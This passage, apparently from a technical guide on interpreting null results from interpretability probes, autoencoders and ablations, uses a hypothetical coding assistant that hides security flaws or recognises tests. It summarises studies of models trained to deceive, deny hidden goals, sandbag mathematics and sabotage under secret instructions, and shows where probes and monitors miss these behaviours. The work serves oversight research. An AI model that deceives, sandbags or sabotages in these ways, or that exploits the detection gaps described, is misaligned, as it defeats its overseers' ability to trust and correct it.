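A linear probe can also miss information that the model encodes non-linearly. Suppose one direction in the coding assistant's activations encodes whether its code is secure, and another encodes whether it tells the user that the code is secure. Its statement is false when the two disagree. If all four combinations are equally common, any linear probe that reads only these two directions has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for false statements, but a small non-linear classifier could identify all of them. Whether the assistant "has" a feature for lying is then partly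 a matter of definition, because its activations encode both facts but the comparison between them may happen only in the classifier.

### A truth probe that seemed to show that the truth had gone

The labels used to fit a probe can also make its readings misleading. Jayabahu built a game to show that a truth probe can score below chance on a model trained to deceive while the truth is still easy to recover. We therefore can't conclude from a below-chance score alone that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

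In the game, the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as "the access flag is currently set to 1". The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. A model that plays well tells allies the truth and rivals the opposite. The model answers with one of two letters, and the code linking letters to values changes on every trial, so a probe cannot succeed just by detecting which letter comes next.

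Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it gave every rival in the evaluation a false answer. A probe fitted on conversations with allies to predict the true bit had an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals at the final layer, averaged over three training runs. A second probe, fitted on allies and rivals together, had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations.

The first probe failed because its labels had two meanings. With allies, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so the examples can't determine which of the two the probe should follow. With rivals, the two are opposites, so a probe that follows the expected answer will rank the trials almost perfectly in reverse. The AUROCs for the truth and the expected answer must sum to one there, so a score of 0.006 for the truth is also a score of 0.994 for the expected answer. If the activations had contained no information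 about the bit, the score would have been close to 0.5.

The pattern held for other models, but not for all of them.

| Model | False answers to rivals | AUROC, fitted on allies only | AUROC, fitted on allies and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained with rewards (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to deceive rivals | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
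| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with rewards but giving every rival the same value | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, trained with rewards but giving every rival the same value | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The models in the last two rows had not learned to deceive. They gave rivals the same value whatever the bit was, so about half of those answers were false. For these models, even the probe fitted only on allies followed the truth fairly well, so ambiguous labels do not always produce a reversed reading.

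Jayabahu's results show that the bit was still in the activations, but not how much of the improvement came from removing the ambiguity. The second probe was also trained on more examples (700 instead of about 350), and these included conversations with rivals. Jayabahu did not keep the second probe's scores on new conversations with allies, which would have confirmed that a single probe detects the truth in both situations. And because the prompt stated the bit, the probe may have been detecting a stored copy of the input rather than anything like a belief.

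The paper cites two earlier studies in which deception probes had AUROCs of about 0.37 after further training or under instructions to deceive. Jayabahu claims that a score below chance is not enough to show that the information is gone, but does not claim that ambiguous labels caused those results.

The same ambiguity could affect the coding assistant. Suppose the developer fits a probe for "this code is insecure" on tasks where the assistant always reports the flaws it knows about. The probe might learn to detect whether the assistant is about to report a flaw. It would then miss the case it was meant to catch, where the assistant hides a flaw and calls the code secure.

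Testing the probe on more examples like those used to fit it would not reveal the problem. In another experiment, Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B with 14 variants of its instructions, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Probes fitted separately to each variant had AUROCs on rivals from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single fixed probe ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. On one variant, both probes were right about every held-out ally, yet on the same rivals the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986. A developer who fits a new probe after each round of training could therefore mistake a change in the probe for the loss of a feature.

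### What a sparse autoencoder can miss

A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary without labels, so it avoids the problem of ambiguous ones. The developer can search the dictionary for an entry that is active on insecure code. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, lists several possible reasons for finding no such entry. The researchers who trained the autoencoder may have recorded the wrong activations, the training data may have contained too few examples of the concept, the dictionary's design may not suit the concept, or the encoder may have failed to find the right entries for an input.

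Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features, so researchers test for gaps on artificial data whose features they know. The survey describes one such test with 128 features. A common dictionary design called TopK, which keeps a fixed number of active entries per input, recovered 98.4% of the features when it kept 20 entries but only 23.4% when it kept 50. Another design recovered all of them when its assumptions about how often features occur were right, but only 3.9% when they were wrong. These figures are weak evidence of how much a dictionary for a real model misses, but they show that one badly chosen setting can cause a search to miss most features.

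Even if the dictionary covers a concept, the concept may not correspond to a single entry. In feature splitting, several entries each represent part of the concept. In absorption, a general entry stays inactive on inputs where a more specific entry is active. For example, an entry for mathematics might be active on most mathematical texts but not on algebra, because a separate algebra entry is active instead.

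Absorption occurs because training rewards sparsity. Using both the mathematics and the algebra entry for an algebra text increases the penalty. If the algebra entry's direction already includes what all mathematics has in common, the autoencoder can reconstruct the text with that entry alone. For the coding assistant, an entry for insecure code might stay inactive on a program that builds database queries unsafely, because a narrower entry for that flaw activates instead. A developer who checked only the general entry would record a null result even though the information was elsewhere in the dictionary.

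#### The 2025 sensitivity study

An entry can also miss relevant inputs for no obvious reason. Researchers usually name entries by reading texts that activate them, which can't reveal similar texts on which they stay inactive. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. They define an entry's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on texts similar to those that normally activate it. Their method has four steps:

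1. Collect 15 short texts that activate the entry, from a sample of two million tokens.
2. Give them to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and ask for ten new texts of the same kind. The prompt contains no description of the entry, so a poor description cannot spoil the test.
3. Run the new texts through the original model and the autoencoder.
4. Count the share of new texts on which the entry is active.

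They applied this to a dictionary of about a million entries for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Most entries scored well, but some that looked easy to interpret did not. Of 1,347 entries with high interpretability scores, 82 (6%) were active on at most half of the new texts and 23 (2%) on at most a fifth.

Poor imitation explains few of the new texts' failures to activate an entry. Human judges compared 62 of the failed texts with texts that did activate the entry, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the entry's usual examples. Real examples got that rating 83% of the time.

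A larger dictionary may include more concepts, but Tian and colleagues found that its entries were less sensitive on average. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries with about 65,000 entries and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million. In a separate set of smaller dictionaries, sensitivity also fell with size for all seven designs they tried. Enlarging a dictionary to cover missing concepts may therefore make each entry's failure to activate less informative.

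These averages probably make the dictionaries look better than they are. The study excluded entries that were too rare to supply 15 examples or that often stopped responding when the researchers shortened the text. These exclusions removed 79% of the sampled entries in the million-entry dictionaries. An entry for deliberately hidden flaws would probably be rare and depend on a long context, so the study would probably have excluded it.

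If the developer knows an entry's sensitivity, they can treat it as a detection rate. Suppose an entry for insecure code is never active on secure code. If its sensitivity is 0.86, finding it inactive on one program multiplies the odds that the program is secure by 1/(1 − 0.86), or about 7. If its sensitivity is 0.2, the factor is only 1.25. As with repeated audits, checking more programs with the same flaw adds little evidence if the entry never activates on that kind of flaw.

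### When an intervention changes nothing

Probes and autoencoders can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. An intervention tests whether it does. If the developer removes a feature from the coding assistant's activations and the assistant still writes the same code, the natural conclusion is that the assistant was not using the feature.

A backup pathway can make that conclusion wrong. Suppose two parts of the assistant each detect that an input comes from an untrusted user, and either is enough to make it add a safety check. Removing either one alone leaves the code unchanged because the other still works, so the developer would record two null results for features that both matter. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that redundant pathways can make a feature look dispensable even though the model normally uses it. Removing features in pairs would reveal the effect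 in this example, but 1,000 candidate features make 499,500 pairs, and a model may have more than one backup.

The developer may also have chosen the wrong feature. Researchers often rank dictionary entries by how closely their activity follows some behaviour on ordinary prompts, and then intervene on the highest-ranked ones. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma-2-9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the top-ranked entry barely altered that probability, while removing the entry ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the second removal changed the activations less.

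Guo and colleagues picked that example after seeing their results, but they also found a mismatch across four pairs of models and autoencoders. They predicted whether removing an entry would raise or lower the model's score for the answer. Predictions based on how closely the entry followed the output on ordinary prompts were right in 17–35% of cases. Predictions based on the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the activations, were right in 91–97%. These figures exclude removals that had no effect.

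Ordinary prompts vary a model's activations only in certain directions. An intervention can push the activations in other directions, and two models that behave the same on every ordinary prompt can respond differently to that push. A feature's strong correlation with hidden flaws is therefore not enough to predict what removing the feature will do.

An intervention can also be too weak or incomplete. Jayabahu tried to make the deceptive models tell rivals the truth by adding the direction from the probe fitted on allies and rivals. On Gemma, additions of up to 1.35 times the typical size of the activations made at most two answers in 1,000 truthful. On Qwen2.5-14B, an addition of 2.18 times the typical size raised the share of truthful answers to 56.9% on trials where the bit was 1. Nobody knows whether a larger addition would have worked on Gemma. The Qwen result is ambiguous because the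 same addition on every trial might push the model towards answering 1 rather than towards telling the truth.

In further experiments comparing reward-trained with instructed deception, Jayabahu removed a direction, but a probe could still read the bit. The removal therefore did not test what the model would do without that information. An unchanged output would be good evidence that the model did not use the feature only if the removal had worked and no backup remained. Even then, the feature might be present without affecting the measured output.

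Positive results also need careful interpretation. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which an intervention changed the model's answer by activating a previously inactive pathway. This effect therefore did not show how the model normally produced the answer.

### What the partition argument proves

In many of these failures, the model is in two different internal states and the tool gives the same reading for both. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves what follows from this by treating any observer as dividing its inputs into a partition, where each group contains inputs it does not distinguish.

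A probe gives only one reading for any one internal state of a model, so if two inputs produce different readings, the model must have been in different states. If the readings are equal, the model may have been in the same state both times, or in two states that give the same reading. When the second is possible, equal readings cannot show that the model fails to distinguish the inputs.

A linear probe usually gives many different states the same score, because it reduces thousands of numbers to one. Any two states that differ only in directions orthogonal to the probe's weights get the same score. For example, a probe for insecure code might score an accidental flaw and a deliberate one equally, even though other parts of the activations clearly distinguish them. This can happen even if the model isn't hiding anything.

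Another probe helps only if it gives different outputs for two internal states that every existing probe maps to the same output. Ten probes that read the same direction therefore rule out no more than one does. By this argument, a tool can prove that a model does not draw a distinction only if the tool's output preserves all the information in the representation it examines.

The proof is short and hard to dispute, but it concerns certainty, not strength of evidence. A probe that merges many states may still fire on 90% of known hidden flaws and never on sound code. When such a probe doesn't fire, the Bayes factor for absence is 10, provided the real flaws resemble the known ones. The proof gives no way to calculate the 90%, so someone has to measure it.

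Researchers also need to check whether the merged states differ in a way that matters. Two different prompts almost always produce slightly different activations, and the difference could be the user's name or an intention to deceive. For the same reason, different probe readings show that the states differ, but not that the difference represents the concept the probe is meant to detect. Mahran treats every distinction as either present or absent, and leaves open how to extend the theory to noisy and partial distinctions.

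### Deception detectors without confirmed deception

Measuring a detection rate requires examples in which the feature is definitely present. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers do not yet have such examples for strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A false statement is not enough to show strategic deception, because researchers must also know what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

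They describe three ways in which an example can get the wrong label:

- The behaviour may be a reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned a response to the name without any aim of making Alice believe something.
- The model may be playing a part. One test from MASK, a public honesty benchmark, casts it as a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility, and the president questions it about a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own posture and expression as a novelist would, so it may have thought it was writing fiction.
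- The prompt may have changed the model's belief. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make it say otherwise. If Gemini had come to believe this, calling itself Qwen was a mistake and not a lie.

The second problem is easy to underestimate because role-play prompts are a convenient way to produce lies. According to Jayabahu, earlier work found AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for probes on new examples of strategic deception. Smith and colleagues note that the same work used a test in which the model plays a trading bot and may lie to its manager about an insider tip. They question whether a model lying within that role is trying to deceive anyone real. Chughtai co-wrote both the earlier work and the paper by Smith and colleagues.

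Wrong labels can make a detection rate almost meaningless. Suppose researchers label 100 transcripts as deceptive, but only 40 contain real deception and the other 60 are role-play. If a detector fires on 60 of the 100, it may have caught all 40 real cases and 20 of the others, or it may have fired on all the role-play and missed every real case. The measured rate of 60% is compatible with any true detection rate from zero to 100%.

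A negative result from a detector is therefore hard to interpret even when the detector itself is being evaluated. If it doesn't flag a transcript labelled as deceptive, it may have missed a lie, or the transcript may not contain one. This ambiguity makes the measured detection rate unreliable, so the developer can't use it to calculate a Bayes factor if the detector later flags none of the coding assistant's 520 tasks.

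Smith and colleagues consider five ways round the problem and conclude that none is enough alone.

| Workaround | Why it may not be enough |
|---|---|
| Detect statements that the model believes are false, whatever its aim | Researchers still have to establish what the model believes |
| Label examples from the model's written reasoning | Deception that the model does not write down gets labelled as honest |
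| Train a model to hold a known belief and lie about it | The belief may not take hold, and a model that hides it well makes this hard to check |
| Study deceptive behaviour that arises without prompting | It has many possible explanations and may not be strategic |
| Hope that a detector built on simple cases also works on complex ones | It may, but nobody can test this without complex cases |

Labels from written reasoning are the most convenient of these, and Smith and colleagues consider them sound for the models of 2025, which generally needed to write out a complicated deceptive plan to carry it out. But a detector that responds only to words about deception would do very well on such examples. It would miss deception by a later model that didn't write its plan down, and the evaluation would not have revealed this flaw.

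A critic could reply that this standard is too strict, since researchers can study deception in animals without settling what the animals believe. Smith and colleagues partly agree. They do not think the obstacles are insurmountable, and they see promise in settings where a model acts as well as talks, because its actions can contradict its statements. For example, if a coding assistant runs a security scan, sees a warning and then tells the user that the scan was clean, the log makes it less likely that the assistant was mistaken, but the false report could still be a trained reflex.

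Better examples would not guarantee that a deception feature exists. A detector can generalise only if different cases of deception have something in common inside the model. Smith and colleagues use the analogy of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, moves in which one piece uncovers an attack by another. The program may have no internal representation of a discovered attack, because each move comes from a separate search through possible positions. If a model's deception arose in a similar way, a search for a deception feature could correctly find none even though the model deceived.

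## Testing and wording a claim that an internal feature is absent

If the coding assistant could not tell its 520 tasks from real requests, evaluation awareness could not explain its clean record. The developer might therefore want to claim that the assistant has no internal feature for "this is a test". Labels for such a feature are easier to get than labels for deception, because the developer knows which tasks came from the battery and which from users.

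### Four different claims

"The feature is absent" can mean any of four things.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| No entry in this dictionary matches the concept | A search using texts that show the concept, and the sensitivity of the closest entries | Another dictionary has a matching entry |
| A linear probe can't read the concept at these layers and positions | A score within limits set in advance, from a probe that detects planted features | The model encodes the concept elsewhere or non-linearly |
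| The concept is readable, but the model does not use it for this output | A removal that worked, a search for backup pathways, and an unchanged output | The model uses it for other outputs or on other inputs |
| The model does not represent the concept at all | A tool that loses nothing relevant, and an agreed definition of "represent" | Nothing, but no present method provides this evidence |

A claim that a feature is absent from one dictionary is the easiest to support and the least informative. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, cite an experiment in which a small sparse autoencoder lacked about a third of the features found in a larger one trained on the same data. The developer should therefore name the dictionary and its size. Measuring the sensitivity of the closest entries, as Tian and colleagues did, would show how often those entries stay inactive on relevant texts.

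The claim that the assistant doesn't use a feature concedes that the information is there, so it depends on removing that information properly. An autoencoder reconstructs the activations h as b + Dz, and some error is always left over. If the developer edits the entries from z to z′ and substitutes the new reconstruction, the error disappears too, and losing it may change the output. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an edit that keeps it:

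h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Keeping the error creates another problem for a claim of absence, because the error may contain traces of the concept. The developer should fit a new probe to the edited activations and confirm that it can no longer detect the concept.

No current method can show that the model does not represent the concept at all. Mahran argues that a probe can show this only if it preserves all of the representation it reads. Even a perfect copy of the activations would not be enough, because activations usually preserve much of the request's wording, and a flexible enough classifier could use that wording to recognise a test even if the assistant had not. Restricting the classifier to simple functions avoids this problem, but the claim then covers only what simple functions can read.

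Asking the model whether it distinguishes two inputs doesn't help either. Mahran proves that a model that falsely says no can behave exactly like one that doesn't distinguish them.

### Setting the smallest effect that matters

The developer chooses the claim about linear probes. They should decide how large an effect would matter before looking at any scores, because afterwards it is tempting to pick a limit that the result already meets.

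The AUROC is here the probability that the probe scores a random test task above a random real request. Suppose that the probe identifies a share r of the test tasks with certainty and can't tell the others from real requests. Then

AUROC = r + (1 − r)/2 = 0.5 + r/2

An AUROC of 0.60 corresponds to recognising 20% of the tests. If the assistant recognised 104 of its 520 tasks and behaved well on those regardless of its habits, the other 416 would still provide evidence, and the upper bound on its flaw rate would rise only from 0.57% to 0.72%. At an AUROC of 0.90, only 104 tasks would provide evidence, and the bound would be 2.8%. A developer who can accept a bound of 0.72% but not 2.8% could reasonably set the AUROC limit at 0.60. Scores below 0.40 would matter just as much, because a probe that is reliably wrong also shows that the model contains the information.

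### Finding the detection limit

This reasoning assumes that the probe can read whatever the assistant can. To check, the developer can plant a feature of known strength:

1. Take activations from real requests only and split them at random into two groups.
2. Choose a direction and add it to the activations of one group, at a known strength.
3. Fit and test a probe on the two groups exactly as in the real comparison.
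4. Repeat with other directions and strengths, and find the weakest feature that brings the score up to the limit.

An idealised calculation shows why this matters. Suppose activations have 4,000 dimensions with equal, independent noise in each, and the probe points from the average of one group to the average of the other. The developer sets aside 200 of the 520 tasks for testing and fits the probe on the remaining 320. The table gives the expected AUROC, with strength measured in standard deviations of the noise.

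| Strength of the planted feature | Direction already known | Fitted on 5,000 examples per class | Fitted on 320 examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.86 |

With 320 examples per class, a score of 0.60 corresponds to a feature strength of about 1.4. A probe given the correct direction would score 0.83 on that feature, so the limit would allow for recognition of two thirds of the tests, rather than the 20% it seemed to allow for. With 5,000 examples per class, the same limit corresponds to a strength of 0.7. A probe given the correct direction would then score 0.70, which corresponds to about 40% recognition. Writing more tasks for this purpose takes fairly little work because nobody has to score the assistant's outputs.

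The noise in real activations is uneven, so the developer has to measure the detection limit rather than calculate it. A planted direction is also linear, so the limit doesn't apply to features that the assistant encodes in some other form. The developer can instead train a copy of the assistant to have a known feature, as with the behavioural controls described earlier. This is a more complete test, but the strength of the feature is harder to set.

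### Random labels and untrained models

To see what scores arise by chance, the developer can shuffle the labels "test" and "real", refit the probe and repeat this a few hundred times. If the refitted probes average well above 0.5, the procedure has a fault, such as choosing the best layer by its score on the held-out examples. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) used this baseline for a probe that detects whether someone has altered a model's activations. The probe was right 95.8% of the time on one model and 75.0% on another, and none of 200 refits on shuffled labels did as well.

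A model with random weights provides a different baseline. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised weights. A language model then tried to explain what activated each autoencoder feature. In many settings, especially with the larger models, its explanations scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. A good explanation score therefore doesn't show that a model learned the feature.

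However, entries from random models tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, while those from later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. A measure that ignored this difference would have missed much of what training added.

If an untrained copy of the coding assistant separates test tasks from real requests with an AUROC of 0.75, the wording of the tasks is enough to distinguish them that well. The same score on the trained assistant would then not be evidence that it learned a feature for recognizing tests. It also wouldn't show that such a feature is absent, because the assistant could still be using the differences in wording.

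### Equivalence testing

Suppose the probe's AUROC on the held-out examples is 0.52. A conventional significance test checks whether the true value differs from 0.5, but the developer needs to know whether it could be as high as 0.60. An equivalence test checks this with two one-sided tests, one against 0.60 and one against 0.40. If each allows a 5% chance of error, both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies between 0.40 and 0.60.

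For independent examples and an AUROC near 0.5, that interval is approximately

AUROC ± 1.645/√(6n)

where n is the number of held-out examples in each class.

| Held-out examples per class | 90% interval | p-value for a difference from 0.5 | Is 0.60 ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.49 | Yes |
| 30 | 0.40 to 0.64 | 0.79 | No |

Neither result is statistically significant, and the one that rules out less has the larger p-value. A non-significant result alone therefore doesn't show whether an effect is present or absent. The developer could also have known in advance that 30 examples per class were too few. With that sample size, the interval around a score near 0.5 is about 0.25 wide and can't fit within the range from 0.40 to 0.60, so no such score could have passed. For an 80% chance of passing when the true AUROC is exactly 0.5, the developer needs about 145 examples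 per class.

A very large sample can lead to the opposite mistake of treating a negligible effect as meaningful. With 20,000 examples per class, an AUROC of 0.51 has an interval of 0.505 to 0.515. The AUROC differs significantly from 0.5, but the effect is well below the smallest one the developer decided would matter.

Reworded versions of one task are not independent, so the developer should estimate the interval by resampling whole families of tasks. A claim about several layers requires every layer's interval to lie within the limits. Ferrara reports the tightest limit the data support instead of choosing one. Readers can then apply their own limit, though it is still better for the developer to commit to one beforehand.

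### Probes tested on known lies and sabotage

A probe that finds planted directions might still miss the states developers worry about. Two studies from 2026 tested probes on models known to lie and got different results.

In *Did you lie?* (June 2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving tested lie detectors on 13 models they had trained to hide something, such as an assumption about the user's sex. The models stated the hidden fact in their written reasoning and denied it in their answers. Two earlier detectors, an activation probe and a classifier based on the model's word probabilities, scored 0.52 and 0.50 in balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, where 0.50 is chance). A new probe reached 0.65. Cooney and colleagues concluded that current detectors could not support statements such as "this model does not believe it has that goal" with 95% confidence.

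In October, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested new probes on seven of those models. Its main probe distinguished lies from honest answers to control questions with a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the best June probe. The new probe read six layers and many tokens, and was trained on 163,016 transcripts. Even simple linear probes on single layers had medians of 0.74 to 0.86 at the deeper layers. The near-chance results from June therefore did not prove that these lies left no readable trace.

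Hollinsworth and colleagues defined their target narrowly, as statements the model believes are false. Most of the false statements in the training data contradicted something established earlier in the same transcript, so the researchers could label these without guessing what the model believed. They then tested the probes in quite different settings.

For sabotage, they used agents that had an ordinary task and a secret instruction to also do something harmful. The tests covered 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena and 628 tasks from BashArena, two collections of test environments for agents. After each action, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for "yes" and "no". The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, slightly above the 0.977 and 0.976 of the strongest monitors that read only the agents' actions. They counted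 the agents' earlier, harmless actions as negatives, which ensured that the probes did more than detect the instruction. But the agents sabotaged because they were instructed to, so these results may not carry over to a model that decides to sabotage on its own.

They also tested eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. They compared probe readings on false denials of a model's own goal with readings on true denials of other goals. Even when a probe had a high AUROC, its failure to flag a denial was not always strong evidence of absence. The table covers five of the models, with the alarm threshold set at a false-alarm rate of 2%. The last column gives the Bayes factor for absence when the probe does not flag a single denial, which is 0.98 divided by the share of lies missed.

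| Hidden goal | AUROC | Lies caught | Bayes factor for absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer business customers to a fictional company, Bird Labs | 0.997 | 94% | 16 |
| Discourage harm to animals | 0.94 | 50% | 2.0 |
| Promote itself over other assistants | 0.90 | 17% | 1.2 |
| Assume that the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% | 1.9 |
| Do badly at mathematics in English | 0.63 | 5% | 1.03 |

The AUROC averages a probe's performance over all thresholds, but a clean reading depends on the threshold in use. A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 can therefore miss 83% of lies at a threshold that keeps false alarms rare.

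The probe's result on the mathematics model could easily have led to a false claim of absence. When the researchers put an example of the model's bad behaviour into the previous turn of the conversation, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. They suggest that the model may not have believed it had the goal until it saw the example. However, a more powerful tool reached 0.80 without any example, so the activations contained information that the probe had missed. The example may also have raised the AUROC by adding visible evidence against the denial to the conversation.

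A clean probe reading may apply only to the kind of user tested. In answers about computer chips, the Bird Labs model recommended the company to business customers 158 times out of 159, and to free users 0 times out of 159. When free users asked about the hidden goal, the probe caught only 2% of the model's denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may take on a different persona with free users, which does not believe it has the goal. A developer who tested only free accounts would have found nothing, and that result might have been correct for those accounts.

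The study also tested lies that nobody had planted for the experiment. Models developed in China sometimes give false answers to politically sensitive questions, and the probes separated these from truthful answers with AUROCs of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. This test used only the clearest cases and left out the 81–92% of answers that a judge placed in between. The study also warns that false alarms may be a problem in real deployments.

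### Limiting a null result to what was tested

Some null results in introspection research are easy to overstate. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the direction for a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injected thought and named the concept in about 20% of trials. An answer counted only if it was also coherent and came before the model's own text could have revealed the concept.

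An independent researcher tried to reproduce this on Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta. None of 400 injections met the criteria, and there were no false alarms in 80 trials without an injection. The exact upper bound on the success rate for zero in 400 is 0.75%, but it applies to the average over all settings. Each combination of concept, strength and prompt had only 20 trials. If the true success rate for one combination were 20%, the chance of seeing no successes in its 20 trials would be 1.2%, but at a rate of 10% it would be 12%.

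At high injection strengths, Llama repeated the concept in garbled text, which shows that the injections reached the model. But the researcher did not run the same code on a model known to pass, and tested only two concepts on a compressed version of Llama. The researcher also found nothing in further trials at other layers and strengths. These results support the claim that this version of Llama did not meet these criteria with these two concepts, at the layers and strengths tried. If that holds, it refutes the general claim that every large model with similar training can introspect in this way. It does not show that Llama can't introspect, or that Anthropic's training explains the difference, as the researcher tentatively suggested.

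Ferrara ran a similar test on eight smaller open models and included more of the checks. The models had to say whether anything in their computation had changed, and trials with no change measured how often they wrongly said yes. Over 11,216 pairs of trials on two of the models, the AUROC was 0.5007, and the equivalence test ruled out an advantage over chance of more than 0.15 percentage points. A copy of one model, trained to report such changes, got all 200 of its test trials right. This perfect score shows that the procedure can detect a strong ability, but it may still miss a weak one.

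The probe described earlier could read the changes, so the information was present but missing from the answers. Qwen2.5-7B was a partial exception, because its stated confidence separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647, even though its yes-or-no answer never varied. A report could therefore correctly say that the model's yes-or-no answer does not reflect this information, but not that the model does not use it. The abstract refers to "the inability of current open-weight models to introspect", but the paper later limits its conclusion to the models it measured, which have at most 15 billion parameters.

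### Stating the assumptions

A claim that a model doesn't use a feature is a claim about causes, and it depends on assumptions that the measurements do not test. In May 2026, Lin and Liu proposed that interpretability papers disclose them, as papers in econometrics do. They ask authors to do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper claims a cause or only an association.
2. Name the strategy that is meant to establish the cause.
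3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusion would change if it were false, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the key assumptions failed.

A claim that the assistant doesn't use its test feature would rest on the assumptions that the feature was completely removed, that the model has no backup pathway, and that the scorer could detect a change in the code. Lin and Liu point out that removal may have no effect because the model spreads the information over many parts of its activations.

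Lin and Liu checked ten papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. They report the same for another 30, but the people who coded those saw only abstracts and basic details, which can't show whether the main text has such a section. The case for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts, because readers can't judge a causal claim without knowing the assumptions behind it. Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors might respond with boilerplate, so reviewers would have to check that the stated assumptions are specific enough to be wrong.

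### Wording the claim

With 5,000 examples per class for fitting and 200 for testing, the developer of the coding assistant might report:

> We tested whether linear probes could distinguish test tasks from real user requests in the activations of version 3 of the assistant. We fitted probes at layers 12, 24 and 36, on the last token of each request. Before looking at the results, we decided that an AUROC of 0.60 or more, or 0.40 or less, would matter. The scores were 0.49, 0.51 and 0.52, and all three 90% intervals lay between 0.44 and 0.57. Probes fitted in the same way reached 0.60 when we planted a linear feature of strength 0.7 standard deviations. With shuffled labels, the probes averaged 0.50, and on a randomly initialised copy of the assistant they scored 0.51. We assume the requests are representative of those users send. We did not test other layers, other tokens or non-linear encodings,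 so the assistant may still be able to recognise tests.

A press release might shorten this to a sentence in which almost every phrase needs correcting: "Interpretability analysis proves that our assistant has no concept of being tested, so its clean record shows how it behaves with users."

| Overstated phrase | What is wrong with it | Corrected phrase |
|---|---|---|
| "Interpretability analysis" | It suggests a search of the whole model | "Linear probes at three layers, on the last token of each request" |
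| "proves" | The test limits the size of an effect, with some chance of error | "had 90% intervals that excluded an AUROC of 0.60" |
| "our assistant" | Other versions may differ | "version 3 of our assistant" |
| "has no concept of being tested" | The probes may have missed a weak, non-linear or differently located feature | "when we used them to separate test tasks from real requests" |
| "so its clean record shows how it behaves with users" | The battery may have missed the trigger, and the assistant may still recognise tests | "This makes it somewhat less likely that the assistant passed its 520 tasks by recognising them as tests" |

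## Reporting a behavioural null result and judging someone else's

A claim about the coding assistant's behaviour needs wording as careful as a claim about its activations, and readers also need the facts behind it. Suppose a developer writes only that 2,600 outputs contained no planted flaws. As calculated earlier, the 95% upper bound on the flaw rate is 0.12% if all the outputs are independent, 0.57% if the five outputs for each of 520 tasks always agree, and 5.6% if the ten wordings of each of 52 scenarios also always agree. Readers can't tell from the developer's sentence which bound applies, and the bounds differ by a factor of almost 50.

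### What a report has to contain

Kaur proposes a template of 22 fields for developers to fill in for each model and each category of harm. She says a laboratory running the evaluation already has all the data the template needs. This is true of the counts but not of every field. One field is the distance between the test prompts and each kind of deployment traffic, including deliberate attacks, and she says elsewhere that she knows of no large public collection of real attacks. Another is the correlation between related prompts, which testers can't estimate from a run without hits.

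Her formula for the effective sample size also defines m inconsistently. In the template, m is the number of outputs per prompt, but in the main text it is the number of related prompts in a family. A developer who drew one output per task and followed the template would get an effective sample size of 520, even if most of the tasks were rewordings of one another.

Her template has no field for the scorer's error rate, the trigger conditions left out, or signs of evaluation awareness. The table below adds these to the parts that matter most for a null result.

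| What to report | Why a reader needs it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour and the scoring rule | They define what the zero counts | Essential |
| Model version, settings and active safeguards | The result may be due to a filter that another product lacks | Essential |
| Trial unit, exact numbers of trials and hits, outputs per input | The bound depends on them | Essential |
| Which inputs are versions of one another | Related inputs provide less evidence | Essential |
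| Upper bound, with its confidence level | Readers may otherwise take zero as the rate | Essential |
| Refusals and failed tasks | A model that did nothing useful also gets zero hits | Essential |
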